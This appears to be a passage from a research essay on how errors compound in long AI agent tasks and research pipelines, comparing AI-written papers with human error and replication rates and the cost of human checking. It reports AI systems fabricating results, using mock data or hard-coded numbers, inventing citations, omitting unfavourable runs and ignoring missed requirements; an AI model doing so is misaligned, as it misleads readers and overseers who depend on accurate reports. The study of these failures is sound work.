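One success among three hypotheses is too little data to estimate a success rate, and the individual verdicts are less certain than they sound. Four cell lines are too few to refute the first hypothesis, so "unsupported" would be a fairer description of it. The success may be overstated, because the audit reused the datasets that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes in the same data, some gene was bound to stand out by chance. Comparing CDO1 with random genes doesn't correct for that, but testing it on new data would.

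### Whether the risk stays constant

The product rule also assumes that step 150 is no riskier than step 5. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that something like this holds for AI agents in general, with time in place of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, its success rate falls like the quantity of a radioactive substance:

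P(success on a task of length *t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes a day's work 50% of the time completes two days' work 25% of the time. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a human less than a minute.

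Ord based the model on data from the evaluation organisation METR, which had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then given the tasks to AI agents. The exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. The fit isn't perfect, because a constant risk of failure implies that the task length for 80% success is about three times shorter than the length for 50%, but Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that it is four to six times shorter.

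Ord changed position in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve for the probability of success, exp(−(*t*/*c*)ᵏ), where *t* is task length and *c* sets the time scale. When *k* is 1, the hazard (the risk of failure at each moment) is constant, and when *k* is below 1 it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. For a given 50% success length, a falling hazard implies higher success rates on very long tasks than a constant hazard does, but lower rates on short ones. With *k* at 0.6, the task length for 99% success would be over a thousand times shorter than the length for 50%, compared with 70 times shorter under a constant hazard.

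But a risk of failure that falls with time across a set of tasks may not fall within any one task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks and 45% on two-hour tasks, well above the 34% that squaring 58% would give. The risk seems to fall with time only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no success curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises within each task.

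Zhao then tested whether the early steps of a task stay equally hard when the task gets longer. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. Each of 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the open model Qwen3-8B attempted each version eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop of 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96.

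Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). Errors also became more frequent within each run. In the first experiment, the success rate over all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than squaring the success rates for the first half would predict. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to the level for short tasks.

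These were small models on an artificial task, so the size of the effect won't carry over to research agents. Its direction is still a reason not to measure *p* on short tasks and use that value in the product rule for long ones. The restart result is also a reason to verify intermediate results, since the next agent can then start from a verified result without the earlier material.

The question remains open for real agent tasks. Zhao reanalysed METR's data using repeated runs of the same task and found no model whose risk of failure clearly fell as a task went on. The risk seemed to rise for most of the stronger models, but that reading requires early steps to be equally hard in short and long tasks, and the experiment contradicted that. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the task lengths they imply for 99% success differ by a factor of 20. Ord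 calls these estimates "deeply uncertain", and a research pipeline that needs 99% reliability can't rely on them.

### Errors that breed errors

A model's own mistakes can raise the risk of further mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the first group they tested, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15.

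To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this self-conditioning, and they argue that a language model learns to continue text the way it began, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Much larger models handled a long, correct history well but still got worse when the history contained errors.

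Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the history also helped. Agents built on reasoning models may therefore avoid self-conditioning, but they still carry errors forward, because careful reasoning from a wrong number gives a wrong conclusion.

### Recovery

Agents can also notice mistakes and fix them, which the product rule leaves out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose that at each step a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and a probability *r* of recovering. If the agent never recovers, 11% of runs last 100 steps without failing. That share rises to 59% when *r* is 20% and to 77% when *r* is 50%. Over long runs, recovery matters more than one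 would expect from the product rule's table.

In research, a contaminated run often doesn't fail. The script runs to the end and the pipeline writes the paper. If contaminated runs never fail, the share of runs that are clean settles at *r* ÷ (*r* + 0.03), where *r* is the rate at which the agent repairs errors per step. That share is 87% when *r* is 20%, but only 25% when *r* is 1%. The repair rate depends on somebody or something noticing the error, and a crash is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong number.

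Keeping earlier states of the work can make errors easier to repair. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that lets an agent return to a point before the mistake and continue from there, which raised success rates on long tasks with several different models. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. In *Into the Unknown*, some agents noticed they had missed a requirement and carried on anyway.

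### Voting at every step

If each step is small enough, a system can correct errors before they spread. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution.

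Their system used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system sampled answers until one of them was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a sampled answer is wrong with probability *p*, and all the wrong samples agree with each other (the worst case), then

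P(vote picks the right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ)

With *p* at 1%, a lead of three votes reduces the per-step error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle perfectly. A lead of four reduces the rate to about one in 100 million and raises that chance to 99%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains need surprisingly few extra votes per step to be reliable. GPT-4.1 mini erred on the order of once in a thousand moves, so a lead of three was enough, and the system made every move correctly.

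The formula assumes the samples are independent, but they were not fully so. Mistakes recurred on some moves, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these correlated errors by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since both were signs of faulty reasoning.

Research steps rarely suit this voting method. The puzzle divides into tiny steps that are known in advance, the prompt gives the strategy, and all correct answers to a step are identical, so a program can count the votes. Designing an experiment has none of these features. Two good designs may have nothing in common, and choosing the steps is much of the work.

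Voting also requires the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one. If a model picks the correct statistical test 40% of the time and the same wrong test 60% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers the chance of a correct choice from 40% to 23%. Requiring a larger lead would lower it further. Shared mistakes of this kind also weaken checks in which one copy of a model reviews another's work.

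Majority voting can bring only small gains, even on a suitable task. In the running-total experiments, Sinha and colleagues found that it let models carry out only slightly more steps. In a research pipeline, voting seems most useful for narrow jobs with one right answer, such as reading a value from a paper.

### Chains and searches

Up to this point a single unrepaired error has ruined the result. Much of research has the opposite structure, where many attempts can fail as long as one succeeds. If each of *m* independent attempts succeeds with probability *s*, then

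P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

If each independent attempt has a success rate *s* of 5%, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 92.3%. The remaining 7.7% is the chance that every attempt fails, which equals the chance that a 50-step chain with a 5% error rate per step is flawless. A 5% success rate is therefore adequate in a search, even though a two-step chain with that success rate per step would succeed only 0.25% of the time.

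The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, but someone still has to recognise the success. Suppose a pipeline produces 100 hypotheses, of which five are true, and a check accepts all the true ones and catches 90% of the false ones. About ten false hypotheses get through alongside the five true ones, so about two thirds of the accepted results are wrong. This problem almost disappears when a proof assistant does the checking, which is one reason searching works so well in mathematics. The attempts also have to differ, because 50 variations on one bad idea will all fail.

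Kosmos is easier to understand as a search than as a chain of dependent steps. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say in the company's announcement, *Kosmos*, that they often run it several times on the same objective to sample different lines of inquiry. Seven scientists who used it estimated that one run's findings would have taken them about six months on average. At the time, METR estimated that GPT-5 succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take a human a little over two hours. With a constant hazard of failure, a model like that would have practically no chance of completing six months of work. Kosmos avoids this problem because its run consists of about 200 shorter tasks, many of them in parallel, and when an analysis fails, usually only that analysis is lost.

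But in Rodriques and Hinks's experience, longer runs are more likely to end up pursuing spurious correlations, and they expect a run's value to start falling beyond some length. Each discovery also depends on a chain of steps from data to analysis to interpretation, and one bad step can invalidate it. Mitchener and colleagues therefore claim only that Kosmos's wide exploration reliably turns up some true and interesting findings, not that Kosmos is always correct. They know of no automatic way to identify these findings, so experts in each field have to go through the reports.

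## Comparing with the error rates of human research

Human researchers also publish many errors, so an AI pipeline can be worth running even if it makes some. The natural standard is the error rate of the people whose work it would replace. But researchers have measured that rate in several ways, and most of the results aren't directly comparable with an audit of AI papers. Scientists also have ways to limit the harm from false findings, and a pipeline that lacks them could do more damage at the same error rate.

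### How many positive findings are true

The best-known argument that human research is often wrong needs only arithmetic. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, considered a field where researchers test many possible relationships, such as whether a gene affects a disease, and report a finding whenever a result is statistically significant. The share of these findings that are true is the positive predictive value (PPV):

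PPV = (1 − β)*R* ÷ (*R* − β*R* + α)

- *R* is the prior odds, meaning the number of true hypotheses for every false one among those tested.
- α is the chance that a test of a false hypothesis comes out significant anyway. Most fields accept 5%.
- β is the chance that a test misses a true relationship, so 1 − β is the chance of detecting it. Statisticians call 1 − β the power of the test.

For each false hypothesis, there are *R* true ones. On average, the true ones yield (1 − β)*R* findings and the false one yields α. The PPV formula divides the first number by the sum of the two. The table assumes 80% power and a 5% significance threshold.

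| Prior odds *R* | Hypotheses that are true | PPV without bias | PPV with 10% bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 94% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 62% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 14% | 5% |

The last column uses Ioannidis's bias term, *u*, the share of analyses that would otherwise have been negative but that researchers report as findings, for example because they tried several analyses and kept the best. Bias adds *u*β*R* true findings and *u*(1 − α) false ones. In an automated pipeline, mock data and hard-coded results have the same effect whenever they turn a negative result into a positive one.

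Prior odds matter a lot for automation because a person who can test only a few hypotheses a year picks the promising ones, whereas a pipeline can also test unlikely ones. Suppose a team tests 100 hypotheses at prior odds of 1. Without bias, it gets 40 true findings and two or three false ones. A pipeline that tests 10,000 hypotheses at prior odds of 0.01 gets about 79 true findings and 495 false ones. That is nearly twice as many true findings, but someone has to check all 574 findings to identify them.

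A stricter threshold would remove most of the false findings. With α at 0.01% and the same power, 99% of the pipeline's findings would be true. Keeping the power that high takes more data, which is often practical when the experiments run on computers. But a stricter threshold does not reduce bias. Even if α and β were both zero, the PPV could not exceed *R* ÷ (*R* + *u*), which is 9% for prior odds of 0.01 and 10% bias. For most findings to be true, *u* has to be smaller than *R*, so a pipeline that tests unlikely ideas needs to have much less bias than one that tests likely ideas.

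Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) pointed out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that testing the same hypothesis again also helps. At prior odds of 0.01, a second positive result raises the probability that the finding is true from 14% to 72%, provided the second test doesn't repeat a mistake in the first.

If a pipeline runs ten experiments on each hypothesis and reports any success, a false hypothesis has a 40% chance of producing a finding instead of 5%. At prior odds of 0.1, the positive predictive value drops from 62% to 20%.

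### The reply to Ioannidis

In a reply to Ioannidis, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false findings are more common than many people suspect, but rejected his claim to have proved that most published findings are false. His calculations give every significant result the same weight, although a *p*-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.049. (The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) With this equal weighting, even 10% bias weakens the evidence so much that a finding in his examples is more likely true than false only if the hypothesis already had at least a 50% chance of being true. Goodman and Greenland therefore called the argument partly circular.

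Ioannidis (2007) replied that the formula works with any threshold, and that bias is too common to leave out of the calculation, so researchers should reduce it. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* describes later criticisms, including that the assumptions are too pessimistic.

This exchange casts more doubt on the title's claim than on the formula. Whether most findings in a field are false depends on *R* and *u*, which are hard to measure for human research. *u* is easier to measure for a pipeline, because a developer can shuffle the outcomes in a dataset so that no real relationship remains, then count how often the pipeline reports one. If that rate is higher than α, the excess is bias.

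### What replication projects found

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies with new data. Between a third and a half replicated, according to a summary by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank.

The most important recent results come from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme with 865 researchers and funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. It sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 of these papers. Reviewers approved each replication plan in advance, and the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

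The new data showed a significant effect in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% when each paper is counted once. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions of success.

SCORE also reran original analyses on the original data, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers the teams could test, 54% reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. Among papers with both data and code shared, those figures were 77% and 91%. In a third set of tests, at least five analysts per paper chose their own methods to answer the same question with the same data. Their conclusions matched the original in 74% of analyses, and 2% found the opposite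 effect.

Sharing requirements seem to help. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) examined 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. It reproduced more than 85% of the claims, and 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant, in the same direction, under other reasonable analyses. But an earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *350+ coauthors study reproducibility in economics* (2024), reported coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Rerunning the code alone can miss such errors.

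There is less evidence from fields closer to what pipelines do. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with 63.5%. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an AI agent recomputed 571 numerical claims from 111 computational-physics papers and came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of them. Some of the larger discrepancies may be the agent's own errors.

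### Mistakes visible in the paper itself

Some errors can be found without new data or code. Psychology articles usually report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which typically reflect the sample size) and a *p*-value. The first two determine the *p*-value, so software can recalculate it. For *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used a program called statcheck to recalculate the *p*-values of 258,105 results. They found at least one inconsistent *p*-value in 49.6% of the 16,695 articles with results that statcheck could read. In 12.9% of the articles, an inconsistency changed whether a result counted as significant.

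Only 9.7% of the individual *p*-values were inconsistent, and 1.4% were wrong enough to change the conclusion. Many of the inconsistencies could be typing errors. But errors that changed the conclusion were more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the rest (0.97%), which suggests that researchers check significant results less carefully or round them in their favour. Statcheck also overcounts somewhat. In 49 articles that other researchers had checked by hand, it flagged 7.2% of *p*-values as inconsistent, compared with 4.3% in the manual check.

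Human errors cluster too. The average article had about 15 results, so if errors were independent and all articles had that many, about 79% of articles would contain an inconsistency, but only half did. The same calculation was much further off for The AI Scientist's papers.

Language models can look for a wider range of mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published machine-learning papers for wrong formulas, calculations, cross-references and other errors with a clear right answer. The model flagged an average of 4.66 errors per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, contained an error that might change a result or its interpretation. In one control-theory paper, a single mistake invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

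Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and found that 263 were real, a precision of 83.2%. The checker found 60% of the 90 errors they planted. Correcting the 4.66 flagged mistakes per paper for both rates gives 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 real mistakes per paper, though planted errors may not resemble natural ones. At NeurIPS, a leading conference, the number flagged per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain this rise, because the count for the first ten pages also rose.

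Machine counts need this kind of validation. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no identifiable work. The authors later traced the supposed phantoms in the papers' source files and withdrew the result, because their own detector had caused the errors. (Fake references do exist, but a far larger check of biomedical papers found only 4,046 likely fakes among 97.1 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.)

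### Why the rates are not comparable

FabScore found fabrications in 47.9% of the AI-written papers it audited, and 50.7% of the papers in SCORE's replications failed to replicate. The similarity between these rates is a coincidence, so it doesn't show that AI systems are about as reliable as social scientists.

| Measure | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE replication | New data show no significant effect in the original direction | 50.7% of papers |
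| SCORE reproduction | The same analysis doesn't give even roughly the same result | 26% of papers |
| SCORE reanalysis | Another analyst draws a different conclusion from the same data | 26% of analyses |
| Statcheck | A *p*-value doesn't match its own test statistic | 49.6% of articles, 9.7% of *p*-values |
| GPT-5 checker | The model flags a formula, calculation or reference as wrong | 99.2% of papers |
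| FabScore (AI-written papers) | A result contradicts the paper's own code, data or logs | 47.9% of papers, 21.2% of claims |

A finding fails to replicate when it conflicts with new data, whereas a fabricated result conflicts with the paper's own records. A researcher who honestly reports results from an unlucky sample has fabricated nothing, but the finding will probably not replicate. A replication could also confirm an invented number that happened to be right. A single failed replication doesn't show that the original finding was wrong, as Tyner and colleagues stress.

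The counts also cover different material. SCORE usually tested one positive claim per paper, often about human behaviour, while FabScore checked every number in the results, mostly from software experiments. A low fabrication rate also does not mean that findings would replicate. A pipeline that fabricates nothing is still subject to Ioannidis's formula, so its findings can fail for all the reasons human findings do.

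SCORE's reproduction tests are the closest equivalent to FabScore for human research, especially the tests on papers with shared data and code. Of those papers, 23% did not reproduce precisely, though a mismatch can come from a different software version. A fair comparison would run the same audit on human-written and AI-written papers from one field, without telling the auditors which were which. Chen and colleagues had no human-written papers in their sample.

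The result would also depend on which AI system wrote the papers. *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of open research problems by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, found that GPT-6-Astra failed none of the conditions that required the paper to match its code. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of them, and the six weakest agents failed between 56% and 84%.

### How false findings become accepted facts

Science has made progress despite its error rates partly because most findings have little influence. Few later studies depend on a typical paper, so an error in it tends not to spread. When a finding matters, other people test it. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a 1994 report that variants of one gene explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density. The report attracted more than 1,000 citations and more than 100 replication attempts. Within three years, the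 original team had acknowledged a laboratory error and reported a weaker effect. Different laboratories usually run such tests, using their own samples and code and sometimes hoping to prove a rival wrong, so they are unlikely to repeat the original mistake.

These protections can fail for a long time. According to IFP, ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, led to thousands of studies over decades before systematic replications showed it to be largely false.

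*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how false claims can become accepted as fact. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and readers update their belief after each published result until they accept or reject the claim. The problem arises when journals and authors favour positive results. In a set of 74 antidepressant trials, 37 of the 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only three of the 24 negative trials were published as negative.

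Suppose the claim is false, α is 5%, β is 40%, and researchers publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones. Out of 1,000 tests, readers will see 50 positive results and 95 negative ones. A reader who doesn't know about the missing results multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12 after each positive result (0.60 ÷ 0.05) and by 0.42 after each negative one (0.40 ÷ 0.95). Readers see about two negative results for every positive one, and each such set of three multiplies the odds by 12 × 0.42 × 0.42, or about 2.1, so the false claim looks more likely as research accumulates.

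With these error rates and a strict standard of proof, a false claim will probably become accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. Below that level, demanding more evidence doesn't help, because the extra evidence is biased in the same way. It does help if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance. This may happen naturally, since a result that contradicts an established belief is more interesting.

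### What automation changes

Automation could fix part of this problem. Writing up a negative result takes a pipeline almost no work. Rerunning computational work is also getting easier, as the physics example shows.

But a pipeline can also build on its own results before anyone outside has tested them. A false finding that would have gone unread in a journal may become the premise of the next hundred experiments. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) lists this compounding of systematic errors among the main risks of closed-loop research, in which AI agents propose, run and interpret experiments in a continuous cycle.

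Deciding what to retest also gets harder as output grows. In SCORE, groups of people predicted with 76% to 78% accuracy which findings would replicate, but none of the three automated methods was consistently effective. Those methods came from a programme that began in 2019, so current models may do better.

The loss of independence is probably the most serious change. Nissen and colleagues assume that each test of a claim can go wrong independently of the others. If ten runs of one model share a wrong formula, they amount to a single test, and a reader who counts them as ten will soon be certain of something false. Similarly, two checkers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they have identical blind spots. In a related failure, Nguyen and Bagci's auditing agent passed overreaching sentences because it compared them with a list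 of claims that were also too broad.

Different AI systems miss partly different errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it.

The right standard therefore depends on how a pipeline's output is used. If people choose which papers to use and test the important findings independently, the human error rate, measured by the same audit, is a reasonable target. The target should be stricter if other automated work will use the results first, or if one model does both the research and the checking. Volume also matters, because a pipeline that matches the human error rate but publishes ten times as much will produce ten times as many false findings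 for the same number of people to catch.

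## What it costs people to check AI research

Checking research mostly takes skilled people's time, which few people track. Peer reviewers usually work unpaid, and authors rarely record how long they spend looking for their own mistakes. The best evidence comes from cases where someone counted or timed the checks: the reviews of the FARS papers, an experiment on reproducing social science, searches for invented references, and studies of programmers.

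### Reviewing the FARS papers

The first public run of FARS lasted 417 hours and produced 166 papers for about $186,000 in computing and model fees, or $1,120 each. Tang and colleagues then put out an open call for reviewers, which drew 583 volunteers, and chose 88 of them, mostly PhD students. Only 55 submitted a review. Over 23 days they wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers, and the other 26 papers got none.

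Reviewers had to do more than in ordinary peer review. They checked each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw outputs, looking for eight kinds of failure, such as invented citations, methods that the code did not implement, and unfavourable runs that the paper left out. Reviewers reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%). FabScore found fabrications in 10% of the FARS papers it audited, but it checked only numerical results.

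At least 31 of those 39 papers were flagged by just one reviewer. Some had no second reviewer, but others probably did, in which case one reviewer with access to the code missed or excused a problem that another reported.

The reviewers also scored each paper on ICLR's scale, where 6 is the mark for acceptance. Nobody gave more than a 6, so a paper could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6. Sixteen papers did, or one for every $11,600 or so spent on production. But 14 of the 16 had a single reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviewers, only two reached the mark, and one or two would have done so if the 6s had been assigned at random. One favourable review is therefore weak evidence that a FARS paper is good, and each further opinion requires another full review.

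The reviewers were volunteers, so their work added nothing to the deployment's $186,000 cost. If they had been paid $100 an hour and each review had taken about six and a half hours, the reviews would have cost as much as the deployment itself. That is a plausible time for reading a paper along with its code and logs.

### Reproducing a published result

Rerunning the original code on the original data is cheaper. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 per study across ten leading economics journals. The American Economic Association spends about $750 per article on its data editor's work. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of a typical economics paper. At these prices, checking a FARS paper would add between a third and two thirds to its cost, and checking one of The AI Scientist's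 $15 papers would cost at least 24 times as much as the paper itself.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues also measured how well people do this work, in events called the AI Replication Games. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published social-science article, find errors in its code, and propose further tests of its conclusions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT, without reading the article or looking at the code and data themselves.

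| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error is one that could affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in how the code builds the main variable. The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams. The difference between these teams in minor errors found could easily be due to chance. The AI-led teams were the slowest and found the fewest errors of either kind.

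The events took place between February and November 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so we can infer almost nothing from the 37% about what an agent could do now. The gap between human-only and AI-assisted teams is harder to interpret. If people check less carefully when they have an assistant, a better one might make them even less careful, or it might find the errors for them.

The number of errors the teams missed is probably the result least out of date. The organisers already knew of coding errors in some of the articles, and the average team missed 85% of these errors. Human-only teams did better but still missed most. The participants had limited time and would become co-authors however well they did, so people with more at stake might catch more.

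A human-only team needed about four hours of combined work to reproduce the numbers. A team that stayed to the end then had about 16 hours of combined work left for everything else, including looking for mistakes in the code and proposing and running further tests. That was not enough to find most of the known errors. A few hundred dollars for reproducing a paper therefore pays for only the easy part of the check.

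### Searching for rare errors

Checking whether a cited work exists takes much less expertise than checking code, but there are far more references than papers. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. Their software compared 97.1 million references with the database records they claimed to match. It then filtered out formatting problems, used a small language model to remove informal or abbreviated titles, and searched four large databases for whatever was left.

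Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. But across the whole period, only about one reference in 24,000 was a detected fake, and errors this rare take a lot of work to find.

Suppose a detector catches every fake reference and wrongly flags only 0.1% of genuine ones. Among 97.1 million references, it would catch 4,046 fakes and raise about 97,000 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 8,400 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

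The general formula for the share of alarms that are correct (the detector's precision) is

precision = π*c* ÷ (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*)

where π is the share of items that are false, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. The table applies the same imaginary detector, with a catch rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, to three bodies of work that differ only in how common errors are.

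| What the detector checks | Share false | Alarms that are correct | False alarms per real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in the FabScore audit | 21.2% | 99.6% | 0.004 |
| Claims in FARS papers | 0.4% | 80% | 0.25 |
| References in biomedical papers | 0.004% | 4% | 24 |

As a pipeline gets more reliable, people who follow up an error detector's alarms spend more of their time on claims that were correct. A detector that is good enough for an unreliable pipeline can be useless for a reliable one, unless its false-alarm rate falls along with the pipeline's error rate.

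Topaz and colleagues got around this by applying several filters in a row. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 flagged entries and found a precision of 91%. For 4,046 detections, that implies about 360 mistakes in 97.1 million references, a false-alarm rate of about four in a million. But every filter can also discard fake references, and the sample could not show how many were lost this way. The search also left out the 23% of references with no PubMed identifier, which include websites, books and other material that is harder to look up. The true number of fakes could therefore be much higher.

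Once a reference is confirmed as fake, publishers still have to decide what to do about the paper. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Topaz favours retraction when the invented references are central to a paper's conclusions and a correction when they are incidental, so somebody has to read the paper to decide. In the same article, the research-integrity specialist Mohammad Hosseini says that real references with inaccurate, biased or incomplete content are a bigger problem. Database lookups can't find those, because the cited work exists.

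### Confirming each case before rejecting a paper

A false alarm takes up the checker's time and does further harm if it leads to a wrongful rejection. ICLR, which received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, therefore had people confirm every suspected case of an invented reference. According to *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026), the conference's software compared references with bibliographic databases and the web but produced many false alarms. For instance, it flagged genuine foreign-language papers if authors had translated the titles into English. The area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, checked the flagged references first, and then the programme chairs checked all of them again by hand. At least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors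 appeal.

GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 300 of the ICLR submissions and reported invented references in 50 of them (17%). Three to five experts had already peer-reviewed each of these 50 papers, and most had not noticed them. The rate may not hold for all submissions. ICLR rejected only 779 papers, or 4%, for rule violations of any kind, although authors withdrew another 5,042.

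The order of the checks also affects how much time people spend. The computational-linguistics conference ACL checked the final versions of papers for invented references only after accepting them. According to ACL's statement on the rejections, senior organisers confirmed the flagged references and the conference then rejected more than 100 accepted papers, all of which reviewers had already spent time on. Topaz and colleagues recommend running the automatic search before peer review, so that papers that fail it never reach a reviewer.

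### Code review under a doubled load

Software companies keep better records of checking than science does. A programmer normally submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the product, and the system stores the time and content of every review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

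Over ten months, the company's pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each of them doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

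The share of pull requests with a written human comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Because the total number of pull requests also grew, the number without a human comment roughly quadrupled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, and dealt with the extra load mainly by approving changes without comment.

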